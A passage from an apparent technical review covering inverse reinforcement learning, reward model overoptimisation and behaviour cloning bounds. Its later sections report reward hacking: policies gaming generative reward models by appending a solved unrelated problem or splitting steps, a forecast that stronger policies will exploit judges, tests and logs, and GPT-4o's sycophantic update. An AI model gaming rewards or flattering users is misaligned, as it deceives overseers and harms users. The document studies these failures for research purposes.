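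But even together, the two conditions are not enough when chance plays a part. Suppose there are two states, and whatever the agent does, it lands in the first 75% of the time and in the second 25% of the time. Both conditions hold, but the agent's actions make no difference, so its behaviour is consistent with every reward, including the true one with its sign reversed. Averaging over actions hides whether their effects differ, and a fitted reward can transfer only if it comes from an environment where they do. The maze and ant results are still good evidence for environments where actions have different effects.

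### The same person in several environments

A second remedy is to watch the same agent in more than one environment. If the analyst had also seen the robot's choice after the building work, they could have ruled out the reward for turning left, which predicts that choice wrongly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that more experiments like this can remove from ambiguity that never affects behaviour, such as a constant added to every state's reward.

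Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a person has the same private reward in every task, such as one for courtesy towards other drivers, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the private reward by binary search. In each state the person may stay forever or move to a reference state worth 0, and the task adds a known bonus for staying. The person stays if the private reward plus the bonus is above 0. If the private reward lies between −1 and 1, each task halves the range of possible values, so ten tasks narrow it to a width of about 0.002. The search runs in all states at once, so a larger environment needs no more tasks.

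If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward. The same task could come up every day, though in that case copying the first demonstration is enough. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner will still make a limited number of mistakes, where a mistake means falling short of the person's best policy by more than $\varepsilon$. With $d+1$ states, the limit is

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

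For 11 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about 1,065 mistakes, each of which the person has to notice and correct.

Both results require a person who always acts optimally, and the binary search is especially sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 and the person mistakenly leaves it on the first question. The search then discards every positive value, so the estimate can't rise above 0 even if every later answer is correct. Circular preferences cause a different problem. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and C is the reference state, the search ranks B above C and C above A. It never compares A with B directly, so it can't discover that the agent prefers A to B.

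Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the expert values randomness as well as reward, which leads to noisy, Boltzmann-like choices. They prove that observing such an expert under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two such experts who share a reward but face different dynamics. Each environment rules out some forms of shaping, and a test on the combined transition matrices shows whether any harmful form is still possible after both are considered.

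### Two environments that are barely different

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this yes-or-no test isn't enough when the analyst has demonstrations instead of the expert's exact policy. Their example has a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. In the first environment, the agent has a 75% chance of landing in the bad state whatever it does. In the second, the chance is 25%, except that one action in the bad state raises it slightly, say to 26%.

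The test is satisfied, but the difference hardly affects behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational expert avoids the worse action 50.2% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 49.8%. The analyst would need to observe roughly 200,000 choices from the bad state for the true rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

In a third environment, the agent can stay in the good state indefinitely and always returns there one step after leaving. The true reward favors staying, while the reversed reward favors leaving at every opportunity. Under the true reward, staying earns 9.5 and leaving earns 5.0, averaged over the two starting states and ignoring the value placed on randomness.

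Their solution is to measure how different two environments are. The rewards that fit the expert in one environment form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and the true reward lies where the surfaces for the two environments meet. If they cross at a shallow angle, rewards far from the true one are still close to both. Their theorem limits the loss in any new environment to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

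where $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the experts fall short of optimal under the fitted reward, $\theta$ is the relevant angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem, including how much randomness the experts like. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the limit. A second theorem covers a reward learned from one expert, which transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough to the original.

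With the standard measure of randomness at strength 1, rewards of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions, just two of the factors multiplying $\hat\varepsilon$ come to about two trillion. This is a worst case, and the grid experiments were more encouraging. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and tested those rewards in a south wind and in still air with the controls shifted round. Transfer improved as stronger wind made the two training environments more different.

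### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations are hard to collect, while changing the friction in a robotics lab or the road conditions in a driving simulator may be easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) therefore lets the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain.

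The analysis assumes an optimal expert with a known level of randomness and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. After the first phase, the upper bound on the loss across the available environments is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. The bound for other environments has an extra term for any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce that term.

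In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten random environments and 100 demonstrations, then tested what it learned in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the "unevenly diverse" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

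| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, one environment only | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| One policy trained to imitate across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

The reward learned from a single environment did worse than the copied policy in both columns. Inferring an objective is therefore not an advantage in itself, and much of the benefit here came from seeing the expert in varied conditions. Actively choosing environments helped most when they were unevenly diverse. The version in the table skips the first phase, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but it did slightly better than the version with the guarantee.

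Given a set of 100 random mazes, the learner often chose demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. These were still useful because an expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same. By choosing its mazes, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

When several rewards are equally plausible given the data, the analyst still has to pick one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes averaging over the rewards that fit. It also finds that the most popular starting assumption about which rewards are likely is biased towards some policies, so an average that relies on this assumption can be biased too.

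*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses a narrower kind of transfer. For example, experts may have demonstrated walking on a slippery floor and running on a firm one, and a robot must now run on the slippery floor. The method learns one representation of the conditions and another of the goal, then rewards the robot for resembling the relevant experts in both respects. Each condition and each goal must appear somewhere in the demonstrations. The method also needs labels for the stages of the task, such as standing, walking and running, and a few expert states from the new combination.

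It achieved the highest scores of the methods compared on four simulated movement tasks, and it improved success rates on simulated assistive robots. The theory behind the transfer assumes that the two representations separate perfectly and that some policy can match both sets of experts. Running on a slippery floor might need a gait that neither set of experts used. The few states from the new combination may reveal that gait, but they also give the method part of the behavior it is supposed to infer.

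### When an action can be ruled out

So far the analyst has known how the environment works but been unsure what the agent wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse case, where the observer can see how well each outcome scores by the agent's own standard but doesn't know what the agent believes about cause and effect. They assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected score under its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the training environment.

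In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Two internal models fit all the original data exactly but make different predictions about what happens next.

| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, healthy blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
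| Original data, all patients | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

In the original data, treatment 1 does better than treatment 0 among patients with healthy blood pressure and equally well among the rest, but an AI using the second model would switch to treatment 0. The models differ on the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was never healthy before the second drug.

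Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change like this. Let $Y$ be the score, between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be the value that the change imposes on a variable $Z$. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out action $d^*$ if and only if some other action $d$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[Y\,\mathbf 1_{Z=z}\big]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{d^*}\big[Y\,\mathbf 1_{Z=z}\big]+1-P_{d^*}(Z=z)$$

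Here $\mathbf 1_{Z=z}$ is 1 when $Z$ already had the value $z$ and 0 otherwise. The left side is the success rate of $d$ if it fails in every case the data don't cover, and the right side is the success rate of $d^*$ if it succeeds in all of them. The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because 0.4 does not exceed $0.2+0.6=0.8$. If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and the success rates in that group were the same, the observer could rule it out, because 0.9 exceeds $0.45+0.1=0.55$. With these success rates, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of patients start with healthy blood pressure.

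Seeing the agent in several environments can tighten the bound. But if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, regardless of the earlier data.

This matters most for someone predicting an existing AI system. Even if they know its objective exactly, they may mispredict its behavior because they don't know its model of the world. It matters less for an engineer who fits a reward to train a new system, since the engineer can give that system a better model.

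### Demonstrators who are not consistent

Almost all of these results assume a consistent expert. Fu and colleagues trained their experts on the true reward, and Villin and colleagues computed theirs from it. Bellot and colleagues allow an agent to ignore small differences in score, or to pursue something closely correlated with the score the observer sees, but it still has to maximise something. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorems also allow the expert to be somewhat suboptimal, but this adds an error term. That term reflects the expert's departures from optimal behaviour, so collecting more demonstrations from the same expert won't remove it.

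Transfer experiments with biased or human demonstrators are rare. Hong and colleagues came close with a study in which ten people played Lunar Lander, but they measured how accurately the analyst inferred the landing pad's position, not how well a policy trained on the inferred reward did in a different game.

The tempted walker shows what such an experiment might find. In a neighbourhood where the route to the vegetarian café passes a donut shop, the walker sets out for the café but ends up eating donuts, so a reward fitted to these destinations ranks donuts first. In a neighbourhood where the route passes no donut shop, the same person reaches the café, and the fitted reward predicts the wrong destination. If the analyst pools equal amounts of data from both neighbourhoods, the best single reward values the two places equally and gives each a 50% chance in both neighbourhoods. The analyst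 can see from this poor fit that one reward over destinations can't describe this person, which data from either neighbourhood alone would not have shown.

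## Whether a fitted reward survives strong optimisation

A developer can also keep the environment the same and optimise the fitted reward harder. Tracking how this affects the true objective takes a very large number of human judgements, because the objective has to be measured repeatedly as optimisation continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a model in place of human judges.

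### A large model in place of people

They treated the scores of their 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to most of those labels, and optimised a language model against each fitted model's score. Then they scored the optimised answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest fitted score. This moves the policy $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats from where it started, so 1,000 samples move it 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score followed these curves:

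$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 0.8 with about 150 samples and drops to 0.53 by 60,000, although the fitted score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the gold scores up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

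One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers a small reward model picked.

| Samples | Answer with the highest fitted score | Fitted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
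| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them.

Well-behaved independent noise would never make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, where a pattern stops holding outside the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long.

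Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though it gained less because it started with better answers.

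Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

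### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the attainable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget $K$ or the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, whichever is smaller.

In their theoretical model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. However cleverly the developer uses the data,

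$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves. First, raising the average of a normal distribution by $\Delta$ takes at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, and shifting the whole distribution achieves this minimum. A limit of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about the rest, so the developer can't expect better than average from them. The best possible policy picks the best relevant response in the data. There are about $2pM$ relevant responses there, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

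If every response is relevant to every prompt, so that $p=1$, the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by one standard deviation. Optimising beyond 8.7 nats in the first case, or 13.3 in the second, does not raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is roughly the right size. A developer with 300,000 comparisons could compare every pair in a group of about 775 responses. That gives a complete ranking, and the best of 775 normal draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The largest possible gain from 300,000 well-chosen comparisons is therefore between 3.2 and 5.2 standard deviations. Noisy labels leave the upper limit unchanged but lower the guaranteed gain by a factor that depends on the noise.

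They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and smaller datasets, down to 600 comparisons, used fewer prompts. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$. As a check, they reweighted the same answers as an ideal KL-penalised optimiser would.

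With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. With noise that changed a third of the labels, the variation explained by $\sqrt{\log M}$ dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

So the benefit of data grows about as slowly as a logarithm, but the evidence for taking its square root is weaker. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest model and did very slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Each fit uses ten datasets, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the two curves are almost linear functions of each other. The larger models favoured the square root more clearly, at least without noise.

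The theory also fits the experiment less closely than it appears to from the numbers. All the test answers were new, so a reward model could judge them only by generalising from other answers. In the theory, comparisons carry no information about responses outside the data, and $p$ has to stand for all generalisation. The theorem also doesn't explain why a gold score would fall. The reward in the proof gives each response its expected value given the data, so a policy that optimises this reward gets, on average, exactly the score the reward predicts. The theorem limits how much data can help, while the fall comes from reward models that use their data less well than the reward in the proof does.

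The rule suggests that a developer who doubles the data can justify about 0.7 nats more optimisation. It doesn't show how much optimisation the original data justifies, because nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model, and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than the theory assumes.

### When a KL penalty fails

The first half of that proof relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, a KL budget no longer limits the fitted score. Kwa and colleagues prove this by slightly raising the probability of one rare event.

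Suppose an error larger than $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ under the original policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average fitted score by at least about 1, with a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.013 nats. Increasing the frequency of errors above a million from once in $10^{18}$ answers to once in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. In both cases the policy behaves as before nearly all the time, so its true value hardly changes. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, both changes would require a divergence of about 1 nat, so targeting larger errors would not reduce the divergence.

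Such policies exist whenever the tails are heavy enough, but training might not produce them. In one of their tests for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues searched for the text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highest. The best text they found scored about 2.6 above the average answer, but the language model was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13 nats and raise the average score by 0.026. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, so worse ones may exist.

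Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out this failure, but it can make the agent ignore extreme outcomes. Profits from trading shares, for example, are themselves heavy-tailed, so an agent with a bounded reward has no reason to care about the largest gains and losses.

The gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models may have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on true value, so the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse. Their favourable theorem wouldn't apply in that case, because it requires the errors to be independent of true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

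### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It uses the fact that if a policy $\pi$ is the best one for some reward under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the reward can be read off from the policy, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

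DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons. The surrogate objective remains, but it is implicit in the policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat human ones. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted it well. With loose budgets, the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, but the largest hardly overoptimised under one of the three methods, which aims for a fixed margin between the better and worse answer.

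For DPO, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the resulting summaries. A developer who chose between models by their fit to the comparisons would therefore have learned very little about which one wrote better summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that are missing from the data. Suppose one comparison favours answer 1 over answer 2, another favours answer 2 over answer 1, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities for the two answers, and it is lowest when those probabilities are equal. A policy that gives each answer 50% minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.1% and the remaining 99.8% to a third answer that nobody has judged. Similarly, the choices of the agent with circular preferences determine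 that A, B and C should be equally likely, but not how likely they should be compared with a new option D.

### Ensembles and pessimism

One remedy is to fit several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. A pessimistic system uses the lowest score any model gives an answer, much as the robot that avoided lava planned for the worst case.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles of small reward models, with a small KL penalty, kept gold scores close to their best level through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, even with 25% label noise. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi got weaker results from combining reward models trained in successive rounds. Averaging the scores did little better than using the newest model alone. Both averaging and taking the lowest score worked considerably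 better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with models of 70 million.

Other methods get their pessimism from a single reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward among those that correlate with the fitted one. It reports better worst-case performance than an earlier method across several environments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more selective, giving less weight to an answer if a small error in the reward model could move its rating from above average to below. In a toy problem with a few deliberately overrated answers, standard training settled on those answers and the true reward collapsed. A uniform penalty helped somewhat but also discouraged good answers. The selective method achieved the highest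 true reward.

Pessimism can also rule out good answers just because they are unfamiliar, and it works only where the candidate rewards disagree. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, every reward model fitted to their choices will give long answers higher scores, and this agreement will be mistaken for low uncertainty about the reward.

### Fresh labels

Alternatively, developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve predicts that if a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score will be $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single reward model. A second stage adds $0.69\,bd$, a third $0.41\,bd$ and a fourth $0.29\,bd$.

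Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 1,000 prompts in each. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, although most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data.

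Wolf and colleagues also got better results when they started each round from the original policy. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, but policies trained that way never recovered from early overoptimisation, and their average gold score in the third and fourth rounds didn't rise above zero.

### Reward models that explain their scores

A policy can learn to exploit even a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a score, rather than outputting only a number. *ScalePRM* (2025) used such models to train others in mathematics and found three ways the training went wrong. In the worst, the policy ended its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model assessed that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on test questions fell almost to zero. This happened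 when the researchers left out format rules, such as allowing only one final answer with nothing after it.

The other two exploited scores for individual steps. If nine steps out of ten are right, the solution scores 90%, but splitting each correct step into five raises the score to 45 out of 46, or 98%. Under a different scoring rule, policies put the whole solution into a single step and got one out of one.

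Format rules and penalties can stop exploits like these once someone has noticed them. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect more capable policies to move from exploiting superficial features, such as length, to fabricating reasoning, then to exploiting the judge's biases, and finally the tests and logs that developers rely on. In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their policies were too weak to do.

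### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model gives every answer one score, so its preferences can't be circular or change with the wording of the question. Experiments that use one therefore isolate the error in fitting a consistent judge and leave out the inconsistency of people. Adding noise to the labels doesn't reproduce that inconsistency. Aouad and colleagues drew their noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the same model they then fitted.

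The gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle, it scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people want, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result among the harder versions of this problem. In a simpler version, a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

Errors in people's judgements, like errors in the fit, can make true value rise and then fall under optimisation. Suppose each answer has a quality $q$ and a level of flattery $f$, which are independent and standard normal under the original policy. People rate answers by $q+f/2$, but flattery, or its opposite, later harms them by $f^2/2$, so the true value is $q-f^2/2$. Even if the developer has unlimited data and the reward model matches the ratings exactly, the policy that maximises the modelled reward under a KL limit raises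 average quality by $\lambda$ and average flattery by $\lambda/2$, with a KL divergence of $5\lambda^2/8$ nats from the original policy. The average rating rises steadily with $\lambda$, by $5\lambda/4$, but the average true value changes by $\lambda-\lambda^2/8$, which peaks at 10 nats and returns to zero at 40.

This has exactly the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, even though there is no fitting error. Ensembles wouldn't help, because every member would give the same scores. New labels from the same people would contain the same mistake, and so would the results of a test that asked users which version they liked.

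Experiments with human labels could show how large this second error is, but they are expensive, and Aouad and colleagues leave both human preferences and actual policy training to future work. The evidence from people is mostly less systematic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge poorly. A textbook with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says that too much training can make a model feel verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows a decline.

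### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

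The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

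This case resembles the flattery example more than the gold-model experiments, where a judge outside the training process recorded the decline. The users who tried the model before release shared the bias in the reward, so their approval was weak evidence that the reward was right. We can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its account an early assessment.

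OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it. Someone who quits their job after an encouraging reply may feel differently a month later, but the reward model is trained only on the thumbs-up.

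## Whether copying behaviour fails less than fitting an objective to it

A developer who distrusts fitted objectives can instead train a policy to predict what the agent did in each recorded situation. This is *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning. If the data cover all three pairs, a good copy of the agent with circular preferences reproduces the cycle, which a Bradley-Terry fit would remove. If the data omit the choice between C and A, the fit extrapolates from the other two pairs, while the copied policy has no example to follow.

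Copying therefore preserves an agent's mistakes. Alice put off her paper until the ninth day, so a copy of her will do the same with every such paper, and a perfect mimic would design a city only as well as the person it mimics. But a copy should do little that the agent would not do, as long as it stays in situations like those in the data, which may not be for long.

### How small copying errors grow

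A copied driver that drifts towards the verge sees a view of the road that the human driver rarely saw, because the human didn't drift. The copy has little data on what to do next, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on this *compounding error*, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the copy $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

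$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because a longer drive gives a car more chances to make its first mistake and more time to suffer the consequences. Suppose the car leaves the road at its first mistake and stays off it, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.001. The car then spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a drive of 100 steps and 18.8 in a drive of 200, nearly four times as many. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average for 100 steps would be 0.1.

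Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, lets it act, and asks the expert for the right action in each situation that came up. The developer then adds these answers to the dataset, retrains the policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. If the final policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions produce, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could return the car to the road at a cost of 2, the limit for 100 steps would be 0.2 at an error rate of 0.001. If the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the limit is no better than before.

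Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Policies trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when standing next to one.

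DAgger assumes that the expert's answers match the expert's behaviour, which is doubtful for an inconsistent agent. If Alice were asked what she would do on day three, she might sincerely say that she would work. A policy trained on such answers would mix her habits with her intentions, so it would no longer copy her, though it might serve her better.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

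The squared term made plain copying look much worse than interactive correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the difference is often smaller. They study cloning with the log loss, the standard choice for language models, which selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ includes the expert's, and that the total reward for the task lies between 0 and $R$. With $n$ demonstrations, and $J$ now standing for expected total reward, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

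$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the copy loses at most 14% of $R$, whether the task takes 50 or 5,000 steps.

The proof uses the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first departure, both see the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and a departure can lose at most $R$ in reward. The older bound, $T^2\epsilon$, is still correct. With $\epsilon=0.001$, about 10% of 100-step drives contain a mistake, and each of those drives loses at most 100, so the average loss is at most about 10, which matches the bound. The new result is that the chance of a mistake somewhere in a drive depends on the number of demonstrations and not on the length of the drive. If every step can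 earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

This requires a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If each step has its own parameters, longer tasks need more data, and DAgger can still have an advantage. Foster and colleagues found that copies of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player did no worse as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences increased the loss, which they attribute to the expert's policy becoming more complex.

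The result is weaker for experts who choose at random among several actions, as Boltzmann-rational agents do. Halving the loss then takes roughly four times as many demonstrations instead of twice. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can ask the expert questions. If no single action changes the expected total reward by much, the growth is linear.

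The expert doesn't have to be good at the task. The theorem compares the copy's performance with the expert's, so it also applies to biased agents. It guarantees that a copy of Alice will perform about as well as Alice does.

### When actions are continuous

This analysis relies on the copy matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A copy can do that when the actions are words or buttons, but a copied steering angle is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances normally die away on their own. In the worst case it constructs, the copy's error when run for $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the smallest error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130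 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

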